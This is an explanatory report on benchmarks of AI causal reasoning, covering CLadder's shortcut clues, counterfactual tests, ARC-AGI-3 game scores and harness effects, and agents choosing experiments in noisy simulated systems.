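Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and gave them to old and new models. Guessing would score 50%. They published these results in October 2026:

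| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 71.0% | |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 75.6% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

### Clues in the questions

Clarke and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect causal reasoning, because CLadder's questions contain clues to their answers. For many questions about the effect of an action, comparing the first two probabilities nearly always gives the correct answer. Another type of question describes two unrelated causes of the same effect and asks whether one cause affects the other. The answer is always "no", or always "yes" if the question says "does not affect". The program prints a correlation in these questions but never uses it.

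A random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, answered 87% of the questions correctly when trained only on superficial features. These included features such as the length of the question, a few of its probabilities and whether it contained certain phrases.

Removing the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing probabilities needed for the calculation lowered accuracy further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above guessing. Small changes of wording sometimes had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after "hard" was deleted from "hard-working".

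New questions don't prevent inflated scores if a model has already learned the question generator's patterns from old ones. CLadder has been public since 2023, and copies are widespread. Four open models that had probably not been trained on it scored between 52% and 64%. After training on 2,000 of its questions, they all scored above 80%, and after 16,000, they all scored above 94%.

This is enough to show that a high CLadder score doesn't prove causal reasoning. Clarke and colleagues also call learned patterns the most likely explanation, but some of their own results don't fit that explanation well. On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest scored 49%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94% when it reasoned first. On the questions with two unrelated causes, where the wording alone reveals the answer, the random forest scored 100%. GPT-5.2 scored 59% and GPT-5.6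 Sol 70%, both with reasoning, so neither had learned the easiest pattern in the test. The gain from reasoning first also suggests that the models were calculating something. And when the graph is removed from a question, a model may still be able to guess it from the story, since tiredness, for example, might obviously affect both coffee and exams. GPT-5.5 probably worked out many of the answers, but we can't tell from CLadder how many.

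Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, found a similar problem in their own question generator. A system could answer 57.9% of the generator's questions about doing and imagining with a simpler calculation from a lower level. The coffee question would have this flaw if tiredness had no influence on who drank coffee, because subtracting the two pass rates in the records would then give the right effect. They filtered out many such questions and checked that the rest contained all the information needed to answer them. They say some of CLadder's questions lack necessary information.

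The filtered test covers 18 types of question, and 13 ask for a probability or a difference between probabilities, which is hard to guess. In May 2026 the small model GPT-5.4 mini averaged 46.1%. Training on 66,603 of the questions raised the score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 24.2% to 51.2%. Models trained this way also did better on seven outside tests than models trained on earlier collections of causal questions. Training on causal puzzles therefore seems to carry over to other puzzles, at least in part.

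### Memorised facts and look-alike questions

CLadder includes some questions that use nonsense words and others whose causes contradict common sense, which keeps models from relying on facts they have read. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on the first kind and 95.2% on the second, almost the same as on ordinary questions. The far smaller models that Yu and Zhou tested depended much more on familiar names. Remembered facts seem to explain little of the strongest models' scores on this test, although these versions are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

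To stop models from using clues in the wording, *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs questions that look alike but have opposite answers. For example, one question asks whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and its partner asks whether the monsoon causes both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test, so a model that copies the answer to the most similar question it has seen will be wrong every time. Other pairs use the same phrasing with different events and reversed answers, so a model can't infer the answer from the form of the question either.

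They tried this on one small model, Llama 3.2 3B:

| Relation between the events | Before training | Trained on answers only | Trained on reasoning steps and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Chain | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Common effect | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% |

The model learned almost nothing from training on answers alone. The version trained on reasoning steps did much better, but its accuracy fell by 16 points on average when Wang and colleagues put the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. A version gradually trained to answer without writing out the steps lost 9 points. The results are weak evidence about leading models, which are far larger, but the same design would be a good test of them.

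### Causes from correlations

Unlike CLadder, which supplies the causal graph in the question, Corr2Cause requires the system to work backwards from correlations. To build it, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, generated all the distinct causal graphs with two to six variables and grouped those that imply the same independencies. Each of the 207,972 questions lists the correlations and independencies among a set of variables, includes the assumption that there are no hidden variables, and proposes a causal claim. The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph consistent with that information.

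In the car example, a flat battery and an empty tank are each correlated with the car not starting, but not with each other. Only one graph fits this pattern, so the claim that a flat battery directly causes the failure is valid. In the rumour example, X and Y agree only because both are linked to Z. The claim that X directly causes Z is invalid, because the rumour could have started with Y.

Only 18.6% of the claims are valid, so researchers report an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's accepted claims that are valid with the share of all valid claims that it accepts. Accepting every claim in the full set would score about 31 out of 100. In 2023, Jin and colleagues found that 17 language models performed close to random. Training helped, but the trained models failed when the variables were renamed or the questions were reworded.

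Models that reason before answering have since done much better. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports scores of 66.3 for o3-mini and 64.6 for DeepSeek-R1, against 33.4 for the best earlier model. Those figures date from July 2025, and later models may well do better. Even a model with a perfect score would have skipped much of the work of finding causes, because the question gives every correlation without sampling error and rules out hidden variables.

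### What would have happened otherwise

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,200 questions about chains of events with invented names. In a typical question, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y, and the model must decide whether Y would occur without X. GPT-4o got 52.8% right, barely better than guessing. When prompted to go through the steps of the problem and check its work, it got 89.4%. Under an earlier step-by-step prompt, 86% of the models' errors came from working through the consequences, even when they had identified the causal links correctly.

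Later results seem to contradict each other. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and all the GPT models they tested, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. They took this as evidence that success on CLadder doesn't carry over to other tests. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% on CounterBench, and that all six models they tried scored between 77% and 86%.

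The instructions probably explain much of the gap. "X causes V1" leaves open whether something else could also cause V1, and Dai and colleagues class the questions as ambiguous. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference got 97.75% of a sample right, but only after practice examples and detailed guidelines. Near-random scores are therefore weak evidence that models can't reason about counterfactuals. The high scores also call for caution, because the random forest trained only on CLadder got 79% on CounterBench.

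Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to test models on questions with no single right answer. They collected 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common, and took many of them from online forums. GPT-5.4 broke each response into causal steps and judged whether the response itself made each step clear. It also marked the response against a list of points that a good answer should cover. The final score is the average of the two marks. GPT-5.5 did best with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and the other four models scored between 52 and 56.

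Missing causal links were the most common fault in weak answers, appearing in about half of GPT-5.5's and 60% to 70% of the other models'. The scores agreed fairly well with human judges, and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the models in the same order when it replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge.

The models did better on science and technology than on history and society, where wars and geopolitics are one of the largest topics. That would fit McCluskey's suggestion, but at least part of the difference is in how the model explains itself, because GPT-5.5's marks for causal steps depended heavily on the prompt. It got 73 for science and 57 for history and society with a standard prompt, but 64 and 68 with one that asked for explicit causal reasoning. These marks also measure whether an explanation is clear and connected, and a well-connected account of a world without smartphones could still be wrong.

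### Adding a dataset

The most demanding written tests give the system data to analyse. CauSciBench uses published studies, textbook examples and artificial data, and scores both the choice of method and the estimate. Published studies are realistic, but their results may already be in a model's training data.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates its test problems from scratch. A program creates a causal model and produces data from it, and a language model writes a matching story. The agent being tested can write and run code, but it often has only noisy measurements of the important variables. Sometimes the correct response is that the question can't be answered from the data.

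In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. How easily water passes through the subsoil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The agent has to say which variables it must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation, or that the effect is not identifiable. Because the subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, it can be used to learn something about farmers who irrigate because of it, but estimating the average effect across all farmers requires further assumptions. Claiming too much from a variable like this was the most common reasoning error.

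Leban and colleagues tested twelve agents three times on each of two exams. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a definite answer on the realistic exam and 90.4% on the hard one. The weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, passed 59.2% and 47.4%. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but recognised only about half of the unanswerable ones. Astra came fourth overall on the hard exam because the ranges it gave for its estimates were too narrow.

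Every model recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but the program had already checked that the story described the graph correctly. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) treats understanding how a system behaves and reasoning causally about it as separate abilities. High scores on CLadder and CausalDS are evidence mainly of the second. They suggest that the best models of 2026 could calculate the effects of a new policy quite reliably if someone gave them a small, correct causal graph. The answer to the coffee question assumes that only tiredness influences both coffee drinking and exam results. In a real school, anxiety or a late-night job might also influence both, and someone would have to find out whether they did.

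## Can AI work out the rules of an unfamiliar world by acting in it?

Written tests give an AI system the variables, and often the causal graph as well. A harder test is to put the system in an unfamiliar environment, tell it nothing, and count how many actions it needs before it can complete tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small computer games released in March 2026, tests AI this way.

### Games without instructions

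*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells with up to seven controls: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do, which objects matter and how to win. Nothing happens between their moves, so they can think for as long as they like. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as the idea that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

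Every move in such a game is an intervention, so the player avoids the confounding that misled the hospital's analyst.

The score measures sample efficiency. If an AI completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An AI that needs twice as many actions as people to complete a level gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning, taking notes or running calculations. Later levels carry more weight, so an AI that completes only the first three levels of a five-level game can score at most 40%. A total of 100% means completing every level about as efficiently as the human baseline, or better.

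The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who attempted it completed it. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games because some people solved each one, but a typical person would fail some of them. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. But participants had little reason to use few actions, since they earned $5 for each game they completed and nothing extra for finishing in fewer actions.

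### From below 1% to nearly 100%

ARC Prize published 25 of the games and keeps the other 110 hidden, using 55 to test companies' models and 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and their rules are deliberately different.

The table gives scores on hidden games. They come from the launch paper, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the running list in ARC Prize's *Results*:

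| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its notes | 62.7% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also kept its reasoning between moves. The list doesn't include the conditions for the other two November scores, but it gives the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two results, so the models with those scores probably kept their reasoning too.

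GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. But that version of Astra cost about $315 per hidden game, while ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

Smaller systems have improved too. Competition entries have to run without internet access. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% in the results ARC Prize announced on December 4. Another entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an open model and a single graphics card for nine hours. It tests a guess about the rules by trying a few actions at a time, then records the guess as confirmed or ruled out.

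### Forgetting or misunderstanding?

In the spring, the models seemed to lack the ability that McCluskey had doubted. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays from two models that both scored below 0.5% on the hidden games. Their most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In a public game called cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth move that another key poured or dipped paint. But it never worked out that it could combine these actions to paint the target pattern.

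The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The mistake did no harm until the second level, where the real rule mattered and Opus never recovered.

Forgetting probably explains some of this. ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that supplies a model's observations, memory and tools, let a model carry forward the notes it wrote in its replies but discarded its private reasoning after every move (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning between moves and summarised older material to save space (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model's score tripled, and it completed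 all six levels of cd82, where no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out such settings so that companies' models compete on equal terms.

Astra's results support the same conclusion. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did. When it kept its reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The extra memory held only what Astra had worked out, and people can remember their own thoughts too. So the higher scores seem to be the better measure of whether Astra can learn the rules, while the lower ones measure how well it does with only its notes.

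But better memory explains only part of Astra's lead. Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness, which limited both models in the same way, and letting Sol keep its reasoning only tripled its score.

### Writing the rules as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness that makes a language model write down its causal model as a program. The program takes the current observation, an action and any hidden information it is tracking, and predicts the next observation. A game then proceeds in four steps, which the model can repeat and combine as it likes:

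1. The model writes a program that identifies the objects on the screen and states what each action does to them.
2. The harness runs every recorded move through the program and lists the ones it predicts wrongly, so that the model can correct it.
3. The model sets a target, and a search program looks for a way to reach it inside the simulated game, without using any real moves. The target can be finishing the level or reaching a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
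4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time. If a result differs from the prediction, it cancels the rest of the plan and gives the model the surprising result.

In one level, for example, the program correctly predicted the results of 138 of the 139 recorded moves, but it predicted that a key would stay orange when the key turned blue. The model added a rule for the object that changes the key's colour, and the new version matched all 139. A search through 795 simulated positions then found a way to finish the level in 15 moves.

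Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with Claude Code and Codex, general tools that let the same models keep notes and run code. All these scores are for the 25 public games:

| Model | General coding tools | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

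Without any tools, these models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. With Schema, Fable 5 completed all 25 games using 57% as many actions as the human baseline.

Scores on public games are less reliable than scores on hidden ones, because anyone building a harness can study the public games first. ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It also found that a harness built by researchers who had seen three of the games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The highest self-reported public score on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is 100.0%, from a system called Tycho in July. Schema's first announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported a score of about 99%. Schema reached that score partly by rerunning low-scoring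 games with another model or setting and keeping the better result. The later table gives a separate score for each model.

To find out which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed one at a time and gave Opus 4.8 the ten public games that take people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
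| Rules in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The version with rules in prose could also keep notes, so better memory explains only part of Schema's advantage. Writing the rules as a program forces the model to make exact predictions, which the harness can test. In one game, the agent without this check made a change that fixed its current level but reduced the share of past moves it could explain from 97.7% to 65.2%. The agent that didn't stop when a prediction failed made 58% of its moves after an earlier failure in the same plan. In one level, it assumed that refuelling stations were reusable, continued for 42 moves after the first failed prediction, and ran out of energy.

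However, a low score on a game doesn't always mean the agent has a bad causal model. In another level, the agent without a search tool started with a program that passed all 252 checks. It had the rules right but had to plan its route itself, and it took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete Schema.

Newer models may need less of this help. In ARC Prize's tests with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for each game's positions and rules. When Astra could also run code, it wrote its own simulators and planners, including a program to compare its predictions with what happened. These notes and programs are causal models that a person can read, at least in part, without running the thousands of tests needed to extract one from an agent's choices.

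### When finding the rules is the hard part

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) presents 70 text games designed to separate discovering rules from seeing and planning. Each game appears as a short string of characters, and the player has a limited number of steps and lives. Many games also have a separate area for experiments. The rules are odd enough that players can't work them out from general knowledge. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them.

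In tests between May and August 2026, Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, including 8 of the 20 hardest. For each game, at least one person had won on a first attempt, but the human players were mostly keen puzzle-solvers, and the study doesn't give an average human score.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, won only 18 games. When Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of the rules and the goal, but no advice on strategy, it won 69, so nearly all its failures came from not knowing the rules. Few tests so clearly separate the ability to discover a causal model from the ability to use one, and Gemini was far better at using one.

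Battleday and colleagues also converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text. Gemini completed every level in about as many steps as people took, though it had scored only 0.4% on the hidden games in their original format. The researchers think Gemini did better in text because ARC-AGI-3 is partly a test of vision. But their harness also kept Gemini's reasoning between moves, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones, so the text format can't account for all of the improvement. ARC Prize doubts that vision was the obstacle, because the right harness could raise a model's score on a game from 0% to nearly 100%.

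Other special harnesses, including one that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, gave models little help on the hardest DiG-bench games. But Zeng and colleagues report that on the 21 public DiG-bench games, switching from a basic harness to Schema raised GPT-6 Astra's wins from 11 to 19 at medium effort, from 16 to 20 at high effort, and from 19 to 21 at maximum effort.

MazeBench, another test of Astra, is a public three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect. Astra with Schema collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms in 36 hours, using 27,819 actions. The top 50 human players had a median of 29 gems and about 137 rooms, and took 65,876 actions on average. Around its 2,600th action, Astra learned that it would slide on ice until something stopped it. About 25,000 actions later, it used this rule in a new ice maze, and all 38 moves of its route went as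 predicted.

### How people learn the same games

In October 2026, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, compared people who thought aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games with AI agents whose reasoning was public. They analysed 144 successful games by 64 people and 119 successful games by AI agents using Schema or one of two similar harnesses:

| | People | AI agents |
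|---|---|---|
| Rules recognised before the player saw them operate | 4% | 7–11% |
| Games in which the player drew an analogy with something familiar | 26% | 22% |
| Games in which the player described a rule only roughly | 50% | 14% |
| Average actions between seeing a rule operate and recognising it | 91 | 24 |

People and AI agents both spent about half of their information-seeking moves testing a specific idea. People more often tried things just to see what would happen than the agents did, and they managed with vaguer models. One player thought an enemy seemed to follow the player's path and planned to lure it on a detour, without working out how far behind it moved. An AI agent in the same game recorded an enemy's patrol as five exact positions and an eight-move round trip.

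The difference in speed partly reflects the instructions people received to put detailed commentary ahead of finishing quickly. The study also left out everyone who failed. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, though people checked samples of its labels and found few mistakes.

The AI agents accepted 593 false conclusions about the rules and later corrected 451 of them, while the people accepted 15 and corrected 11. Liu and colleagues point out that the agents' errors are easier to spot because agents write their beliefs down. But the agents won these games with no sign that they had corrected the other 142 mistakes. A win is therefore good evidence that an agent understood enough of the rules, but weaker evidence that its whole causal model was right.

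People may still be better at carrying a causal structure from one situation to another. Xiang, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Grounding Before Generalizing* with OpenLock, a virtual room with a door and seven levers, only three of which matter. The player has 30 attempts to find three sequences that open the door. Like a blicket detector, the room has a hidden causal structure that the player can discover only by trying things.

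With a text description of the room, all four models found the sequences in fewer attempts on average than people. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time and needed an average of 9.1 attempts, compared with 20.7 for people, who succeeded 65% of the time. The players then faced a new room with the same causal structure but a different arrangement of levers. People's average fell by a third, to 13.9 attempts, and they were faster from the first sequence onward. Gemini's average fell by 19%, to 7.3, but it became faster only after finding one sequence in the new room. The other three models showed no reliable improvement.

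This looks like a real difference in how the models used what they knew, but it didn't make people better at the task than Gemini, which needed fewer attempts without earlier experience of the structure than people needed with it. The models also read about the earlier room's solutions in their prompt instead of finding them by playing. The models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are several generations behind those that later did so well on ARC-AGI-3.

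### Is this limited experience?

GPT-6 Astra starts an unfamiliar game with very little experience of it, but with an enormous amount of experience of other things. Whether learning the game counts as learning from limited experience depends on how closely those other things resemble it.

In the worst case, a model would be trained on imitations of the games. ARC Prize warns that a company could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them until hardly anything in the hidden games was new. It believes something like this happened, by design or by accident, with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 once used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code. The models' training dates are another reason for suspicion. According to dates collected by Zeng and colleagues, no model whose training data ended before the March launch scored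 above 7.8% on the hidden games. The data for Opus 5 ended in May and the data for GPT-6 Astra in April, both after the launch.

However, those were also stronger models in general, so the dates alone aren't conclusive. Fable 5's training data ended in January, when only three early games were public, and it still completed all 25 public games with Schema. DiG-bench is better evidence. Its games came out in August, after the training data for both Opus 5 and Astra ended, so neither model can have learned about them in training. Most of the games are still private. Opus 5 won 50 of the 70, and Astra won 19 of the 21 public ones with only the basic harness.

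AI models may still have practised on similar games. Battleday and colleagues suspect that companies now train models in so many artificial environments that a new short game often falls somewhere between ones the model already knows. People also draw on earlier experience, so it would be unfair to count such experience against only the AI. One player in the think-aloud study, for example, took an object for a teleporting pipe from Mario.

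For someone who wants to use an AI in a new situation, the important measure is how many experiments it needs there. By that measure, the best models of late 2026 can learn from limited experience, at least in small artificial worlds. This contradicts the prediction that AI would need a lot of experience in an unfamiliar environment before acting well. But the argument about feedback also implied that AI would do well wherever it could run quick tests, and these games allow a test with every move.

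### Worlds that always give the same answer

ARC Prize writes that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Closed-ended goals help the player because every level has a solution that can be reached with a handful of controls. A player who makes a mistake can also restart the level. Liu and colleagues add that many rules have immediate effects that are visible close to their cause. They recommend new games with delayed effects, hidden states, chance and rules that contradict common sense.

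Determinism helps even more. The hospital needed about 150 patients in each group to detect the drug's effect because patients given the same treatment had different outcomes. In a game where the same action in the same state always has the same result, one trial is enough to learn its effect there. One failed prediction is also enough to prove a rule wrong, and Schema depends on this. If the key turned blue only 60% of the time, no program that predicted a single colour could match a long record of moves, and a failed prediction could be due to chance rather than a mistake in the model.

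## Can AI find causes in noisy systems with few experiments?

Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, a factory or a hospital can respond differently to the same action. Hidden factors also distort the records, and every experiment takes time and resources.

With 150 patients per group, as in the hospital trial, testing 25 treatments separately would take 7,500 patients. If some treatments worked only in pairs, testing all 300 pairs would take 90,000. An investigator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose which causes to test, how large to make each test and when to stop. Between May and November 2026, researchers published five sets of tests of how well AI agents make these choices.

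### Repairing a greenhouse

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to repair failing production systems, such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. In ACED-REPAIR, the part published in October, a hidden cause has reduced a true objective that the agent never sees. Instead, the agent sees a reported outcome that usually follows the true objective but is sometimes misleading. The agent can change about 25 controls and measure 26 signals.

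One of these worlds is a greenhouse whose yield has fallen. Irrigation runs at about 12.1 pulses a day, when 25.6 would be best. This leaves the plants short of micronutrients, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield. The agent can measure the leaf damage but not the shortage behind it. It has 15 experiments, and an investigation might go like this:

1. The agent measures 400 units of the greenhouse as they currently run. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are correlated with yield, but only because a hidden factor, the planting cohort, influences them all.
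2. It changes some controls on a fresh batch of 400 units. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause, so they look like partial successes. Three other controls reduce the yield above a certain dose.
3. It raises the irrigation frequency, sees the yield go up, and tries several settings to find the best one.
4. It recommends a fix. It also names the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlations, and the direction in which each effective control works.

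With 400 units in a batch, an agent can usually detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. The number of experiments is therefore a tighter limit than the noise, since testing 25 controls one at a time in both directions would take 50. The score for a fix is

benefit = (objective with the fix − objective with no change) / (objective with the best fix − objective with no change)

and a fix passes at 0.9. The best irrigation setting raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre a week. If yield were the true objective, a treatment that raised it to 900 would score 0.6, and a pass would require 1,005. If the loss were also proportional to the distance from the best setting, the agent would have to get within about 1.4 pulses of it.

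Chen and colleagues assign roles to the controls at random, so knowledge of greenhouses doesn't help. This stops agents from repeating their training data, but it also stops them from using the kind of prior knowledge that lets people learn causes from little data. For example, an agronomist would probably check the irrigation early in a real greenhouse.

### What the agents could and could not repair

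An agent's answer is accepted if both the fix and the explanation pass. GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%, averaged over three runs on the same 54 worlds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. Scores varied considerably between runs, with Sol scoring 43%, 22% and 31%.

Finding a fix that worked was easier than explaining it. Astra's fixes passed in 53% of worlds, but the rate depended heavily on what was hidden:

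| What makes the world difficult | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported outcome but not the true objective | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| The best dose lies between too little and too much | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly together | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| The correlation points the wrong way | 56% | 39% | 38% |
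| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for Opus come from a larger set of 540 worlds. For Astra, 6% means one success in 18 attempts.

When there are two independent causes, fixing one improves the outcome, and an agent can easily mistake this for the full solution. If each cause accounted for half of the loss, fixing one would score only 0.5. Subgroups are difficult because a treatment that helps half of the units and harms the other half may have no effect on average, so the agent has to examine the groups separately and treat them differently. The subgroup worlds also contain a second cause. Opus wrote exactly the right policy for the subgroups three times, but always left out the fix for the second cause.

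The agents got stuck at different stages. In their first runs, Astra and Sol tested an effective control on its own in more than 90% of worlds, but in only about half did they try a fix that would have passed. Their failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus tested an effective control on its own in only 59% of worlds. Agents that tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time.

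A simple script did almost as well as the best agent. It measures one batch, ranks the settings by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, then searches for the best dose of one or two of them. On the same worlds, the script fixed 51% and Astra fixed 53%. On the set of 540, the script fixed 52.8% and Opus fixed 36.5%. Correlations are evidently useful for deciding what to test, even though they are poor grounds for choosing a fix. The script also never solved the last two kinds of world in the table, so agents may fail there as much because the problem is hard as because of the limits of AI.

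### When someone else asks the question

In ACED-QUERY, the other part of the test, the agent receives a question that names the effect or decision to investigate. For example, it may have to find a way to detect disorders earlier without increasing the burden of false positives. The right answer is an expanded metabolic test, which raises early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and leaves false positives almost unchanged.

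Nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% of the simpler yes-or-no questions correctly under their best set-up. On harder questions, which asked for lists of causes or for decisions like the one above, Opus 5.5 scored 94%. When Opus had to guess without data, it scored 49% on a larger set of such questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the harder questions, but its answer was accepted in only one of the 54 repair worlds. Many models can make a specific comparison once someone has narrowed the problem down to it, but narrowing it down seems to be a separate skill. Astra, the best at repairs, scored only 41% to 77% on the harder questions, depending on how the harness organised its work. The agents had four turns for each question, which may have suited some models better than others.

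### Right predictions from an incomplete model

An agent can also predict an outcome correctly without knowing most of the causes in a system. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of crystals whose properties determine their resonance frequency. Usually, the agents could also change one crystal's properties. They then had to predict the frequency of another crystal that followed the same equations and write down the causal graph.

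In May 2026, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of worlds with six variables, using only 20 records and no experiments. But its causal graphs had an F1 score of 0.47 (1 is perfect), because it found only about a third of the true arrows. All the arrows it drew were correct.

It could do this because the prediction needed only the arrows into frequency, and it had found all of those. Suppose that

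- Frequency = 10 + 2 × Temperature + 3 × Conductivity
- Conductivity = 5 + 0.5 × Temperature

The first equation is enough to predict a new crystal's frequency from its measured temperature and conductivity. Predicting the effect of heating the crystal also requires the second equation, because heating also changes its conductivity. Heating it by 10 degrees adds 20 to the frequency directly and another 15 through conductivity. Someone using only the first equation would predict an increase of 20 instead of 35.

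With five records and 20 experiments, GPT-5.2's graph score rose to 0.80, and its predictions were right in 80% of worlds. As with the orbit models, the system that predicted more accurately had a worse causal model.

Hidden disturbances had a similar effect on GPT-5-mini in worlds with four variables. Disturbances to the other properties left its predictions about as accurate as before but lowered its graph score from 0.79 to between 0.61 and 0.70. When the disturbances could also affect the frequency, its prediction accuracy fell from 48% to between 26% and 40%.

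### Badly chosen experiments

A good experiment on direct causes holds other factors fixed. In the earlier example, a valve fills a tank, which sets off an alarm when full. Someone who only opens and closes the valve will see the alarm respond and may conclude that the valve controls it directly. If they hold the water level constant, the valve has no effect on the alarm.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make comparisons like this. The agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names, and they paid for each observation and more for each experimental case. In results from November 2026, 94.4% of the classifiable errors in linear systems arose before the agent had run an experiment that could show whether the variable was a direct cause. Usually the agent had never experimented on that variable.

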